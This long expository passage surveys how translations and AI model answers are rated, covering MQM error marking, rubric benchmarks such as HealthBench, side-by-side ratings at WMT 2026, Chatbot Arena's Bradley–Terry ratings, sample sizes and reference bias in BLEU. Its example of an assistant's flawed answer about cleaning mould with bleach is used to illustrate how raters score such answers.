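Individual marks are much less reliable than the rankings they produce. When the MQM raters repeated the work two months later, only 29% of their marks overlapped with their earlier ones, and only 12% also had the same category and severity. These raters marked about a seventh as many errors as WMT's raters had on the same segments, so they may have been working quickly. Still, a single mark is better treated as one rater's judgment than as proof of an error.

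### When a good translation breaks the rules

A segment without errors scores 0, however dull it is. This matters little for news, but in a novel, a good translation may differ from a competent one only in ways that nobody would call errors.

In *How Good Are LLMs for Literary Translation, Really?*, Zhang, Zhao and Eger (2025) tested this with paragraphs from books such as *Jane Eyre* and *The Metamorphosis*. For each rating method, they counted how often the published human translation was rated above those of the best machine systems, which included GPT-4o and DeepL. Four students, one per language pair, used a simple 0-to-6 score, MQM, and best–worst scaling, in which the rater picks the best and worst of four or five translations shown together. Professional translators gave simple scores and highlighted errors and good solutions without assigning MQM's categories or severities.

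| Way of rating | Students preferred the human | Professionals preferred the human |
|---|---|---|
| Marking errors | 42.7% | 62.8% |
| Score from 0 to 6 | 42.5% | 94.4% |
| Best–worst scaling | 82.1% | 100% (one translator, 14 paragraphs) |

So with MQM, the students judged nearly 60% of the human translations no better than machine output. According to the paper's abstract, best–worst scaling identified human translations 80 to 100% of the time, which fits the two averages in the last row. The students' rate with this method ranged from 66.7% to 95% across language pairs.

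Some of the students' marks show what went wrong. One Chinese translator had turned "griffins" into "monsters" because griffins mean little to Chinese readers, and the student marked it as an accuracy error. Another had replaced a German Latin school with a "prestigious school", and the student marked that as a mistranslation. Both students could justify the penalty by pointing to the source. Requiring raters to give a reason protects free wording only if they can tell why the translator chose it.

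In *MQM shows the power of a gold-standard evaluation*, Reiter (2024) accepts this objection but praises MQM for giving translation researchers an agreed standard for testing cheaper methods. Literary translators add and omit things deliberately, so those choices should not be counted as errors.

MQM explains only part of the result. The same students did no better with simple scores, and their MQM ratings were still better for human translations on average, with 1.3 error points per sentence against 1.7 for GPT-4o. Ties also count against MQM here, because the students found no errors in 16.6% of GPT-4o's translations and a human translation can't beat a score of 0. Each language pair had only one student, so one person's habits could also change the figures considerably.

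The professionals' results are harder to explain away. Their overall scores favored the human translation 94.4% of the time, but their marks favored it only 62.8% of the time when Zhang and colleagues subtracted the number of errors from the number of good solutions. This count ignored severity, so it wasn't MQM, but it suggests that the overall scores reflected something the count missed. The test also assumes that the published translation is better. That is reasonable for these books, but a test with this assumption can't show whether machines have caught up.

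### A second pass over the marks

If raters miss errors the first time, they could look again. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) gave professional translators segments that already had MQM marks and let them delete or change those marks or add new ones. The earlier marks came from the same rater, another rater or one of two automatic systems, and the raters were not told which. The texts were English–German and Chinese–English news translations from WMT's 2023 campaign.

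Raters kept more than 80% of their own earlier marks, 62% to 67% of another person's, and just under half of a machine's. Even when reviewing their own work, they found 30% more errors in Chinese–English and 41% more in English–German, so raters evidently miss many in a single pass.

To see whether the second pass improved the ratings, Riley and colleagues checked how often two groups with no raters in common agreed on which of two translations was better, or that they were equal. In English–German, agreement rose from about 57% after one pass to about 65% after two. In Chinese–English, it rose from about 53% to 57%. Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, since both groups can miss the same errors, but most changes in the second pass marked errors that the first had missed, which is an encouraging sign.

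Raters also agreed better with the twice-checked human ratings when they started from the machine's marks than when they started from nothing, and they took slightly less time. To test whether raters were simply accepting what the machine showed them (anchoring), the researchers planted false major errors on random words that no one had marked. The median rater left 8.8% of them unchanged in Chinese–English and 13.5% in English–German, though one English–German rater left 78.8% unchanged.

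Most raters were therefore not strongly anchored, but a team that hired that one person would have a serious problem. It could easily find such raters by planting a few false errors in every batch. The test was also rather easy, because a false error on a random word looks wrong to anyone who checks it, whereas a good model's false errors are plausible. Newer models mark errors more like people do, though still not closely. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, found that GPT-5.2 caught 44% of the errors that professionals had marked, far more than the other models they tried. Some of the remaining disagreement was about where an error started and ended, and some was about whether it was an error at all.

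Raters who start from a machine's marks could also overlook errors it missed, if they stop searching once they have dealt with the marked ones. There is little sign of this in the figures. People working from scratch found 2.7 times as many errors as the machines. When they started from the machines' marks, they ended up with roughly 2.5 times as many in Chinese–English and 2.8 times as many in English–German.

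### Marking an assistant's answer

Suppose someone asks how to clean mould off bathroom tiles with bleach, and an assistant answers:

"Great question! Mould is a problem in many homes, and it's good that you want to tackle it. Dilute the bleach as the label says, wipe it on, leave it for ten minutes and rinse. Bleach gets rid of mould for good. Enjoy your sparkling bathroom!"

The phrase "for good" makes the answer's claim false, because mould comes back if the room stays damp. A rater who knows something about mould can highlight the phrase and mark it as a major accuracy error, much as she would in a translation.

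The answer also fails to warn that bleach gives off poisonous gas when mixed with certain other cleaners, including some limescale removers, which a person cleaning a bathroom may well have to hand. The rater has no text to highlight for this error. In a translation, she could highlight the missing words in the source, but here there is no source. She could use something like ESA's "missing" tag, but then she has to decide what the answer should have included. Another rater might add advice to wear gloves, open windows and keep the bottle away from children, and it isn't clear where the list should stop.

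The padding falls somewhere between the two. A rater can highlight the first two sentences and the last one, but none of them is wrong, and any one alone would be harmless. The problem is that together they make up nearly half the answer's words, which is a fault of the answer as a whole.

Translation also has some faults without a clear span. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) describes an automatic rater that looks for accuracy, fluency and consistency errors separately, because each needs different evidence. Checking accuracy requires the source and the translation, checking fluency requires only the translation, and checking consistency requires the whole document. A consistency error, such as two names for one person, may have no single location, and FACET leaves such cases out of its list of marked spans.

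Suppose a second assistant gives the same cleaning instructions without padding. It warns the user never to mix bleach with other cleaners, but it also falsely says that bleach gets rid of mould for good and won't fade towels. If false claims and missing warnings count as major errors, and each instance of padding counts as a minor one, which answer is better depends on the scoring rule.

| Scoring rule | First answer | Second answer | Better answer |
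|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 weights (major 5, minor 1) | 12 | 10 | Second |
| Same, with padding as a matter of taste (0) | 10 | 10 | Tie |
| 2021 weights, but only for faults with a span | 7 | 10 | First |
| Major 10, minor 1, and the missing warning critical (100) | 112 | 20 | Second, by far |

Two raters could agree on every fault here and still disagree about which answer is better. The method that produced the weight of 5 would not resolve this, because it favours weights that keep systems in a stable order, and a dangerous omission in one answer in a thousand barely affects that order. Someone has to decide how much padding is as bad as a missing warning. A rater who just picks the answer she prefers also makes this decision, but doesn't record it.

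### Writing the criteria first

A rubric is another way to deal with the missing warning. Somebody decides in advance what a good answer to a particular prompt should contain. The best-known example is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, it has 5,000 health conversations, each with its own criteria, and 262 physicians from 60 countries took part.

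Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. An answer earns 7 points if it "states that antibiotics do not treat viral infections" and loses 8 if it recommends a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed one. The median question in the paper's sample had 12 criteria, and about 30% of all the criteria described things to avoid. A language model, GPT-4.1, decides which criteria an answer meets. The score is the total for those criteria divided by the highest possible total.

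The points apply to only one conversation, so a physician can give a warning 10 points where it could save a life and leave it out of the scoring where it is irrelevant. Freitag and colleagues dropped the critical level because they had no such knowledge of how readers would use the text.

Agnoli and colleagues used HealthBench to test the AI Overviews that appear above Google's search results. The Overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy but only 21.6% for completeness. A rater marking errors could have missed much of the incompleteness, because omitted advice leaves no text to mark. The physicians who wrote the criteria may also have listed more than anyone would put in a short summary, so some of the omissions may not be faults.

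For the bleach question, a rubric might give 8 points for warning against mixing cleaners and 4 for explaining that mould returns in a damp room, and take off 5 for claiming that bleach removes it for good. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents summarise clinical evidence, uses a formula that also stops scores from going below zero:

score = max(0, points earned − penalties) / all positive points available

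The first answer gets no points and a penalty, so it scores 0. The second scores (8 − 5) / 12, or 25%. Nobody thought to write criteria for the second answer's false claim about towels or the first answer's padding, so neither is penalized. A rater marking errors would catch the towel claim if she knew about bleach, but she might never think of the warning. For an answer that matters, it would make sense to use both criteria and error marking.

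### Checking the criteria

A rubric replaces some of the rater's judgment with its writer's, so somebody needs to check the criteria as well as the scores. In *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), annotators wrote two to ten yes-or-no questions per prompt without seeing any answers, so that they couldn't fit the criteria to an answer they liked. The questions had to cover needs the user hadn't stated, such as places to rest on a walking tour for elderly people. Two people wrote each rubric separately, and a senior reviewer merged them and removed anything subjective.

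Other projects have experts review draft criteria. In *MedDialogRubrics* (2026), a criterion stays if at least two of three experts vote to keep it. *EvidenceAgentBench*'s developer wrote the first rubrics alone and released them while physicians were still marking each criterion "keep", "edit", "delete" or "unsure". Scores from those drafts measure agreement with one person's idea of a good answer. According to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), at least three physicians adjudicated every example in HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's 2026 follow-up.

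On that benchmark, GPT-5.4 beat doctors who had unlimited time and internet access, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. The significance of this result depends on the benchmark's criteria, just as the claim of human parity in translation depended on the raters.

Specific criteria seem to make experts' judgments more consistent. In *DischargeBench* (2026), which tests assistants that explain hospital discharge instructions, physicians gave most conversations a 4 or 5 for overall quality. They agreed the conversations were good but could not reliably say which were better. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) compared criteria written for each medical case with broad ratings of the consultation. The total score on the case criteria had a reliability of 0.915, where 1 is perfect, while the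 broad ratings varied more.

The gain for automatic judges can be large too. *RubricsTree* (2026) introduced a set of yes-or-no criteria for health assistants and measured how closely automatic scores matched those of six clinical experts. Agreement was 0.876 with the criteria and 0.291 with an existing method that scored each answer as a whole. The developers chose the comparison method, so the gap may be wider than usual.

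Experts can still disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. On 3,000 examples from HealthBench, Agnoli and colleagues found that agreement between two physicians was 0.681, where 1 is perfect, and agreement between GPT-4.1 and physicians was 0.707. This level of agreement is enough to justify using the model as a grader, but it leaves considerable doubt about any single decision. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which uses Chinese medical cases, had two groups of physicians make the same 82,500 decisions. Disagreements often involved answers that were broadly plausible but left important points implicit, such as when to go to an emergency department. In the bleach example, "use the product safely" would cause the same kind of disagreement.

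Physicians' time is expensive, so developers increasingly have models write the rubrics. RubricBench shows that this can make judgments much less accurate. It contains 1,147 pairs of answers for which people had chosen the better one, and many of the worse answers are longer, better formatted or more confident. Ordinary model judges picked the right answer 40% to 47% of the time. Judges that first wrote their own rubrics reached about 58%, and human-written rubrics added roughly another 27 percentage points. The pairs were hard by design, so the gap is probably smaller for everyday answers. But only the rubrics changed, so the models were better at checking criteria than at thinking of them.

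*RubricRAG* (2026) found a similar weakness in medicine, where models captured the general intent of a physician's rubric but missed detailed clinical criteria. Showing the models rubrics for similar questions helped. A survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), warns that a poor generated rubric can be worse than none. That may be true of some rubrics, but the judges in RubricBench did better with their own rubrics than without any.

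Developers also use rubrics to train assistants, by rewarding a model for each criterion that its answer meets. *Rubricon* (2026), a method for generating and refining rubrics, compares scores from its generated rubrics with scores from the physicians' rubrics in HealthBench, and also uses HealthBench conversations in training experiments. Gaps in a rubric matter more in training. In a test, a missing criterion leaves one false claim about towels unpenalized, but in training it means that the rewards don't discourage the model from making similar claims.

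## Side-by-side comparison, rater noise and sample size

Raters don't need a list of criteria to say which of two outputs is better, because comparing the outputs helps them see what each one left out. For example, someone who couldn't list everything a good answer about bleach should contain will still notice that only one of two answers warns against mixing cleaners.

But a comparison only ranks translations. Suppose one system translates the German sentence about the cancelled concert as "The concert is tomorrow" and another as "The concert are tomorrow." Any rater will prefer the first, although both leave out the cancellation. An absolute score, such as a number from 0 to 100, can record that both are bad. Comparisons may be enough for a developer choosing between two models, but not for a hospital deciding whether to use machine translation for discharge letters at all, because even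 the best system available may not be good enough.

Absolute scores are useful for this only if raters apply the scale consistently, both from person to person and from day to day. Translation researchers have recently tried to improve consistency by showing raters several outputs at once.

### Why WMT gave up ranking and came back to comparison

Between 2008 and 2016, WMT's raters ranked translations against each other, so a system's place depended partly on the systems it was compared with. A decent system would look poor if raters happened to see it mostly beside excellent ones. A statistical model can correct for this by inferring each system's strength from all its comparisons, but Zouhar and colleagues point out that an inferred strength is harder to interpret than an average score. Ranking also suited single sentences better than documents, because every system's version of an article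 won't fit on one screen.

Scoring each translation alone, known as direct assessment, removed both problems but created others. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), reviewing the history of WMT's methods in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, report that direct assessment becomes reliable at 15 or more judgments per item, and that under it good human translations came to score below machine output. A rater who scores ten translations of one article on separate screens also reads the source ten times, and she may penalise an odd phrase in the third translation but let it pass in the ninth.

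Contrastive ESA keeps the error marks and the 0-to-100 score but puts several translations of the same document on the screen. To test it, Zouhar and colleagues had professional translators rate English–Japanese translations of 97 segments from news, social media and short videos. Nine machine systems and one human produced the translations. Raters saw one to four at a time, and some translations appeared twice to check whether raters agreed with themselves. Differences in the table are average gaps in points out of 100.

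| Translations on screen | Seconds per segment | Gap between two raters | Gap between one rater's two scores | Average score of all ten | Rank of the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 20.0 | 9.7 | 72.9 | 5th |
| 2 | 55.4 | 19.0 | 14.1 | 79.7 | 4th (tied) |
| 3 | 53.7 | 17.0 | 10.5 | 76.9 | 3rd |
| 4 | 59.3 | 19.0 | 8.4 | 76.8 | 3rd |

Showing raters three translations at a time worked best overall. They needed 31% less time per segment than with one and agreed more with each other, but individual raters were no more consistent in their own ratings.

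The time saving is the firmer result. With three translations on screen, the gap between the best and worst systems' average scores also shrank, from 22.4 points to 18.7. When scores bunch together, raters differ by fewer points even if they agree no better on what is good. Part of the ratings reproduced the ranking from all of them only slightly better than before, scoring 0.813 rather than 0.802 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

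In a smaller trial, with different raters and only four of the translations, Zouhar and colleagues kept one translation on screen and changed the instructions. They added a tutorial, described what each part of the scale meant and restricted scores to steps of five points. The gap between raters fell from 15.9 to 13.4 points. That drop was almost as large as the one from showing three translations, so anyone who can't redesign the screen could start with the instructions.

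The format also affected how human translation scored against machines. When raters saw three translations at once, two systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro (83.2) and Algharb (82.6), scored above the human translation (81.3). When raters saw one at a time, four systems did, and the human translation was 4.9 points behind the best system instead of 1.9. The smaller gap is perhaps more believable, since hurried raters have undervalued human translations before.

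The scores also depended partly on the format. The same ten translations averaged 72.9 when raters saw them one at a time and 79.7 when they saw them in pairs, so a 75 from one format doesn't mean the same as a 75 from another.

Side-by-side comparison can also bias scores. A translation's position on the screen made very little difference, but a stronger neighbour alongside it lowered its score by about half a point on average, and a neighbour with similar wording lowered it by about 0.2. These effects are small, but the gap between the top two systems was only 0.6 points. Zouhar and colleagues chose neighbours at random, so every system gets its share of strong ones.

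### Comparing while marking errors

Song and colleagues asked whether comparison helps raters who already mark errors in detail. Professional translators judged Chinese–English and English–German news translations in three ways: MQM on one translation at a time, MQM on two side by side, and choosing the better of two, with ties allowed. For each translation, the same three translators used all three methods. The researchers chose to pair systems of similar quality.

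Raters were much more consistent with side-by-side MQM. When two translations contained the same error, raters who saw one translation at a time marked it consistently in only 27% of cases in Chinese–English and 45% in English–German. Raters who saw both together did so in 68% and 79% of cases. Consistency also rose, to 47% and 64%, for translations that raters had not seen together. Song and colleagues suggest that comparing translations had sharpened the raters' standards. But the one-at-a-time ratings were from 2023 and the side-by-side ratings from 2024, so another year of practice may account for some of the gain.

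Agreement on which translation was better improved less. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Method | Chinese–English | English–German | Ties (Chinese–English, English–German) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MQM, one at a time | 0.22 | 0.23 | 7%, 7% |
| MQM, side by side | 0.25 | 0.36 | 17%, 12% |
| Plain choice | 0.24 | 0.24 | 19%, 16% |

Raters who only chose the better translation agreed with each other barely more than raters who never saw the two together. Song and colleagues think that choosing without marking errors is harder than it looks, because the rater has to weigh accuracy against style. The low tie rate for ordinary MQM isn't a strength, because two equally good translations get different scores if a rater marks a shared error in one and misses it in the other.

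For ranking systems, though, the plain choice did well. All three methods ranked the systems the same way in all five Chinese–English pairs. The plain choice reversed one English–German pair, but the difference was not significant. It also cost about a third less than MQM. A team can probably skip the error marks if it only wants to know which system is better. If it also wants to trust individual judgments, it should have raters mark errors while they compare outputs.

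### WMT's 2026 campaign

WMT (2026) adopted the three-output screen for its 2026 ratings and showed raters the surrounding document. It also stopped giving every system the same number of ratings. In earlier years, automatic scores had helped decide which systems people would rate at all. The organisers now wanted people to rate every submission except broken ones, which was possible only if weak systems received fewer ratings.

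*Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026) shows how to divide rating effort among systems. In the simplest version, raters first score every system on a few items. A program then picks the next system to rate with a probability proportional to 1 divided by its current rank. Among 15 systems, the leader would get about 30% of the new ratings and the last about 2%, compared with about 7% each under an equal split. The ranks change as scores come in, so a system with unlucky early scores can still move up.

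The researchers simulated this with about 290,000 ratings from 37 earlier WMT campaigns. They measured how closely each method reproduced the full ranking, counting mistakes near the top more heavily. On a scale where 1 is perfect, dynamic sampling averaged 0.951 across different budgets and an equal split averaged 0.924. But dynamic sampling is less precise lower in the ranking, which matters to a university team that wants to know whether its system came twelfth or fifteenth.

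Dynamic sampling could also distort the absolute scores. Zouhar and colleagues warn that raters may become stricter as they see more and more good translations over the campaign. With three outputs per screen, dynamic sampling may also put strong systems mostly beside other strong ones, and a strong neighbour lowers a system's score by half a point. Both effects would make the top systems look slightly worse than they are but probably wouldn't change their order much.

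Kanojia and colleagues reanalysed the ratings that WMT released, in which 383 raters judged 48 systems. Human translation from scratch came first. Human post-editing, in which a person corrects a machine's draft, came eighth when every segment counted equally, but second when they averaged within each document first.

The reason is that raters scored a whole spoken video as one item but split a software document into as many as 37 items. In the data rated for Kanojia's own submission, speech made up 20% of the segments but 66% of the documents. Human translators did far better than that submission on speech, so averaging by document favoured them. The right calculation depends on whether the user has more videos or more software to translate, so more ratings would not settle it. The overall rankings are also rough because human translations were available for only six of the 16 language pairs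 in the analysis, and raters judged different systems on different texts.

### How votes become a rating

Chatbot Arena relies on the plain choice. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". To turn the votes into a ranking, the site uses the Bradley–Terry formula, the same one that links a reward model's scores to preferences. On the scale usual for such rankings, with R for a model's rating, the chance that A beats B is

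P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

If A has 1,300 points and B has 1,200, the exponent is −0.25, and A should win about 64% of the votes that aren't ties. A program finds the ratings under which the actual votes would have been most likely. As with reward scores, only the gaps matter, so the ratings would not change if every model got worse by the same amount.

The formula lets a site rank models that voters have never compared directly. If A is 100 points above B and B is 100 above C, then A should beat C about 76% of the time. By September 2024, Chatbot Arena had 129 models and almost 1.4 million comparisons, according to *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024), but voters had compared only 3,455 of the 8,256 possible pairs, so the site had to use the formula to estimate the rest.

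This assumes that one number sums up a model's strength against every opponent. Two versions of the same model may fail on the same prompts, so their records against other models could be a poor guide to how they compare with each other. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) tested corrections for this similarity on Chatbot Arena votes. Over all votes, the corrections improved predictions only slightly, and in several tests the gain was indistinguishable from zero. The plain formula therefore seems adequate for the overall table, but it is weakest for comparing a new version of a model with the last one, which is the comparison its developer cares about most.

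Ties are a bigger difficulty. Kreutzer and colleagues report that ties rose from 29% of arena votes in 2023 to 40% in 2024. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* gives only 20.4% for all votes up to September 2024, probably because it leaves out "both are bad" votes. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) counts the two separately, with 18.7% ties and 17.0% "both are bad", which together make up more than a third of the votes.

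A common way to handle a tie is to count it as half a win for each model. Suppose that 64% of the voters who have a preference choose A. With no ties, A's rating lead is 100 points. It shrinks to 70 points with 29% ties and to 59 with 40%, even though the split among voters with a preference stays the same. Some of the alternatives in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* treat a tie as a separate outcome with its own probability, so ties need not pull the two ratings together in this way.

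A tie can also mean that the answers are equally good, that the voter doesn't know enough to tell them apart, or that the voter hasn't read them. The "both are bad" option removes some of this ambiguity by adding an absolute judgment, but its meaning can change over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* found that such votes had become more common and tested whether changes in the prompts, the models and the site explained the increase. It attributes the part of the increase that these didn't explain to stricter voters. That is plausible, since people get used to good answers, but prompts that had become harder in a way nobody measured would also produce this increase.

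### Why raters disagree

Two raters may give the same translation different scores because one was careless, one is stricter, or they want different things from it, and each cause needs a different remedy.

Carelessness shows up when the same person rates the same output twice and gives different scores. In the contrastive ESA trial, raters who saw one translation at a time differed from their own earlier scores by 9.7 points and from other raters' scores by 20.0, so a good part of the disagreement came from individual raters' inconsistency. Some of that inconsistency is honest doubt about borderline cases, but like carelessness, it raises scores as often as it lowers them, so averaging over many ratings removes it.

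Differences in strictness are more regular. If one rater gives two translations 80 and 70 and another gives them 60 and 50, they are 20 points apart on each but agree on which is better and by how much. In the MQM data that Freitag and colleagues collected, professional raters' average scores spread about 20% around the mean in English–German and about 30% in Chinese–English. The best Chinese–English machine system had 5.03 error points and the worst had 5.85, only 16% more. If strict raters had judged the best system and lenient ones the worst, the order could easily have reversed.

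Freitag and colleagues avoided bias from differences in strictness by having each rater judge all ten translations of a document, so that a strict rater was strict with all of them. In WMT's 2020 campaign, raters had scored different documents for different systems. Researchers can also standardise the scores by subtracting each rater's average and dividing by the standard deviation of her scores. This works well if raters get a similar mix of outputs, but if one rater happened to get the worst translations, standardising would wrongly raise her scores as if she had been strict. In a side-by-side vote, a strict voter is strict with both answers, so her strictness doesn't affect which one she prefers, though it can affect whether she votes "both are bad".

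None of these remedies removes disagreement between people who want different things. Suppose two people ask how to poach an egg. One wants a single sentence, and the other wants to know why the water shouldn't boil. They may read the same two answers carefully and make opposite choices, and each would make the same choice again next week. Collecting more votes would show how many people have each preference, but it would not make them agree.

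To tell these causes apart, researchers need several people to judge the same outputs, and some of those people to judge them twice. WMT can arrange this, though in 2026 about four-fifths of the translated segments got only one rating per system. An arena usually can't, because each visitor writes their own prompt and votes on it once. Researchers therefore can't tell a careless vote from one that reflects an unusual preference.

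### How many ratings are enough

Random noise shrinks with the square root of the number of ratings. To detect a difference half as large, a researcher therefore needs four times as many. For votes between two models, a rough rule is

n ≈ 2 / (p − 0.5)²

Here *p* is the true share of voters who prefer the better model, among those with a preference, and *n* is the number of such votes needed for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result (the test's power). If *p* is 55%, *n* is about 800, and if *p* is 52%, *n* is about 5,000. When 40% of votes are ties, the total votes needed rise to about 1,300 and 8,300.

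Freitag and colleagues estimated that a stable ranking needs 951 ratings per system in English–German and 3,720 in Chinese–English, where the systems were closer in quality. WMT's campaign that year had collected roughly 670 and 1,720 usable ratings per system for the same language pairs, using a noisier method. Some of the differences between the two rankings may therefore have been due to chance, in addition to the effect of WMT's less expert raters.

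Kreutzer and colleagues cite a similar figure, about 1,500 source texts, for separating close translation systems with adequate statistical power. By the rule above, a test with 500 prompts per language, more than most assistant benchmarks have, can reliably detect a preference only if it is about 56% or higher, assuming one verdict per prompt and no ties. That is enough to distinguish a good model from a mediocre one, but often not enough to distinguish two leading models.

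Kreutzer and colleagues illustrated this by comparing two small models, Aya Expanse 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, on up to 500 prompts in each of 23 languages, with GPT-4o choosing the better answer. In Hebrew, Aya scored 0.93, meaning that its share of wins exceeded Qwen's by 93 percentage points, and a few prompts were enough to establish that lead. In Chinese, even 300 prompts were not enough to show which model was better. In English, Aya lost by 21 points. Aya led by 49 points on average across all languages, but that average would not help someone choose a model to use in Chinese.

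Despite the Chinese result, one model may still be better than the other. A test of 300 prompts can't show which, but a larger one might. A very large test can also find a statistically significant difference that no user would notice, so researchers should report the size of a difference as well as its significance.

Testing many languages at once also raises the chance of a false positive. With the usual 5% threshold, 23 independent tests of two identical models would show at least one "significant" difference about 69% of the time. WMT guards against this with the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here a result would count only if its p-value were below about 0.002, so detecting a real difference would take more prompts.

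Better ratings can partly make up for having fewer of them. WMT's quick ratings had barely separated eight English–Russian translations, but Popov and colleagues distinguished six groups among them with in-house raters and seven with professionals. These raters worked far more slowly, so the total work was hardly less. Still, more quick ratings might never have separated the translations as well, because adding hurried raters doesn't reveal an error that nearly all of them miss.

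### When averaging loses information

Averaging raters' scores works well when they are all trying to measure the same thing and their mistakes cancel out, but badly when one of them has seen something the others missed. Suppose three raters give "The concert is tomorrow", a translation from German, scores of 90, 90 and 10. The average of 63 suggests a translation with some flaws, but this one means the opposite of the source, and two raters failed to notice. A routine quality check might even remove the third rater as an outlier. Someone who reads German could settle the matter in seconds, so a large gap between scores is a good reason to have another person check the translation before averaging.

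Even an accurate average can mislead if raters want different things. If half of an assistant's users always prefer short answers and half always prefer long ones, a model that writes short answers and one that writes long answers would each win 50% of the votes and get the same rating. Two models that nobody can tell apart would also split the votes evenly, but it wouldn't matter which of those a user got. With the short-answer and long-answer models, half the users would get the one they like less.

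With three models, the votes can even form a cycle. If a third of voters rank the models A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with two-thirds of the votes. Every voter is consistent, but Bradley–Terry has to give all three models the same rating and predict an even split for every pair. Those predictions would all be wrong, and collecting more votes would narrow the confidence intervals without correcting the error.

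A publisher that will print one translation for everybody can reasonably choose the majority's favourite. An assistant can answer different people differently, so its developer loses more by averaging their preferences. If 60% of users prefer short answers, a single reward model given only the prompt and the answer will tend to score short answers higher for everyone, including the 40% who prefer long ones. Separate ratings for different groups or kinds of request would preserve some of that difference, but each group would need enough votes of its own. Splitting 5,000 votes among ten groups leaves 500 for each, too few to detect the 52% preference that the whole set could have revealed.

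## Reference answers and the bias they introduce

A laboratory that can't afford thousands of ratings can pay an expert once to write a good translation or answer, and then compare every new output with it. Raters can use the reference even if they don't know the source language or the subject. But the expert chose one correct version out of many, and that choice can affect the results.

A metric may give higher scores to outputs that happen to share the reference's wording, and a human rater who can see the reference may do the same without noticing. The test texts can introduce a separate bias before scoring begins. If they are themselves translations, they contain translationese, the traces that translation leaves in wording and syntax, and some systems handle such text better than others.

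### How a metric rewards copied wording

Suppose the source is *Der Arzt riet ihr, die Tabletten nicht mit Alkohol einzunehmen*, and the reference is "The doctor advised her not to take the tablets with alcohol." One system translates it as "The doctor advised her to take the tablets with alcohol", which omits "not" and reverses the advice. Another correctly translates it as "Her doctor warned her against mixing the pills with alcohol". The table shows how many of each translation's word sequences also occur in the reference, counted as BLEU counts them.

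| Length of sequence | Wrong near-copy | Correct paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| 2 words | 8 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| 3 words | 6 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| 4 words | 4 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

The paraphrase contains "her" twice, but BLEU counts only one because the reference has only one. It multiplies the four proportions, takes the fourth root, and cuts the result by about 10% because both translations are one word shorter than the reference. The wrong translation scores 71 out of 100, and the correct one scores 0.

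A translation can lose points unfairly because its wording differs from the reference. Over a whole test set, this effect cancels out between systems only if they all depart from the reference's wording about equally often, so it puts a system that habitually translates more freely than the others at a disadvantage.

### Rewriting the references

Human translators often follow the source phrase by phrase, so their references may favour systems that translate just as literally. Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020) tested this in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, using 22 systems and 1,997 sentences of English–German news from WMT's 2019 campaign.

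A translation agency supplied a second ordinary reference, and other linguists there rewrote both references as heavily as they could without changing the meaning. One headline in the test was "The Bells of St. Martin's Fall Silent as Churches in Harlem Struggle." The original German reference keeps that order, while one paraphrase begins with the problems in Harlem's churches and presents them as the reason the bells are falling silent.

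The researchers compared BLEU's ranking of the systems with WMT's human ranking, using Kendall's tau. Tau is 1 if the two rankings order every pair of systems the same way, and 0 if they agree on as many pairs as they disagree on. It was 0.72 with the original reference and 0.79 with its paraphrase, so BLEU put about eight more of the 231 pairs in the same order as the human ranking. Paraphrasing the second reference helped less, raising tau from 0.76 to 0.77. On the 2018 campaign's data, tau rose from 0.75 to 0.91.

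The paraphrase made more difference among the best systems. Human raters ranked Facebook's system first, but BLEU ranked it sixth among the seven systems they rated highest when it used the original reference. With the paraphrased reference, BLEU ranked it first.

Freitag and colleagues also compared three systems that differed in how natural their German was. The first was trained only on sentences paired with their translations. The second added a step that rewrote the output in more natural German. The third used back-translation, so it was also trained on ordinary German text paired with machine-made English versions.

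| System | Human rating | BLEU, original reference | BLEU, paraphrased reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired translations only | 84.5 | 39.4 | 12.5 |
| With rewriting step | 86.1 | 34.6 | 12.7 |
| With back-translation | 87.8 | 37.9 | 12.9 |

With the original reference, BLEU ranked the literal system first, though human judges ranked it last. With the paraphrased reference, BLEU matched the human ranking, but the gaps were only 0.2 points, and a random ranking of three systems would match one time in six. It is more convincing that the literal system lost its leads of 1.5 and 4.8 points over the other two. A developer relying on the original reference would have rejected both improvements, and the paper raises the possibility that earlier researchers did the same.

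The matching word sequences help explain the result. The most frequent four-token matches between the Facebook system's output and the original reference were stock phrases such as *sagte er* ("he said") with the punctuation around it. Matches with the paraphrased reference were more often names and facts, such as "Wheeling, West Virginia" or the magnitude of an earthquake. A system matches the stock phrases by keeping the source's sentence structure, but it has to get names and facts right however it arranges the sentence.

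Raters judged the paraphrases slightly less accurate than the originals (81.8 against 85.3 for the WMT reference). So the most accurate reference isn't necessarily the best one for a metric. Using all four references at once didn't solve the problem either. BLEU's tau was only 0.75, probably because the two literal references still supplied most of the matches.

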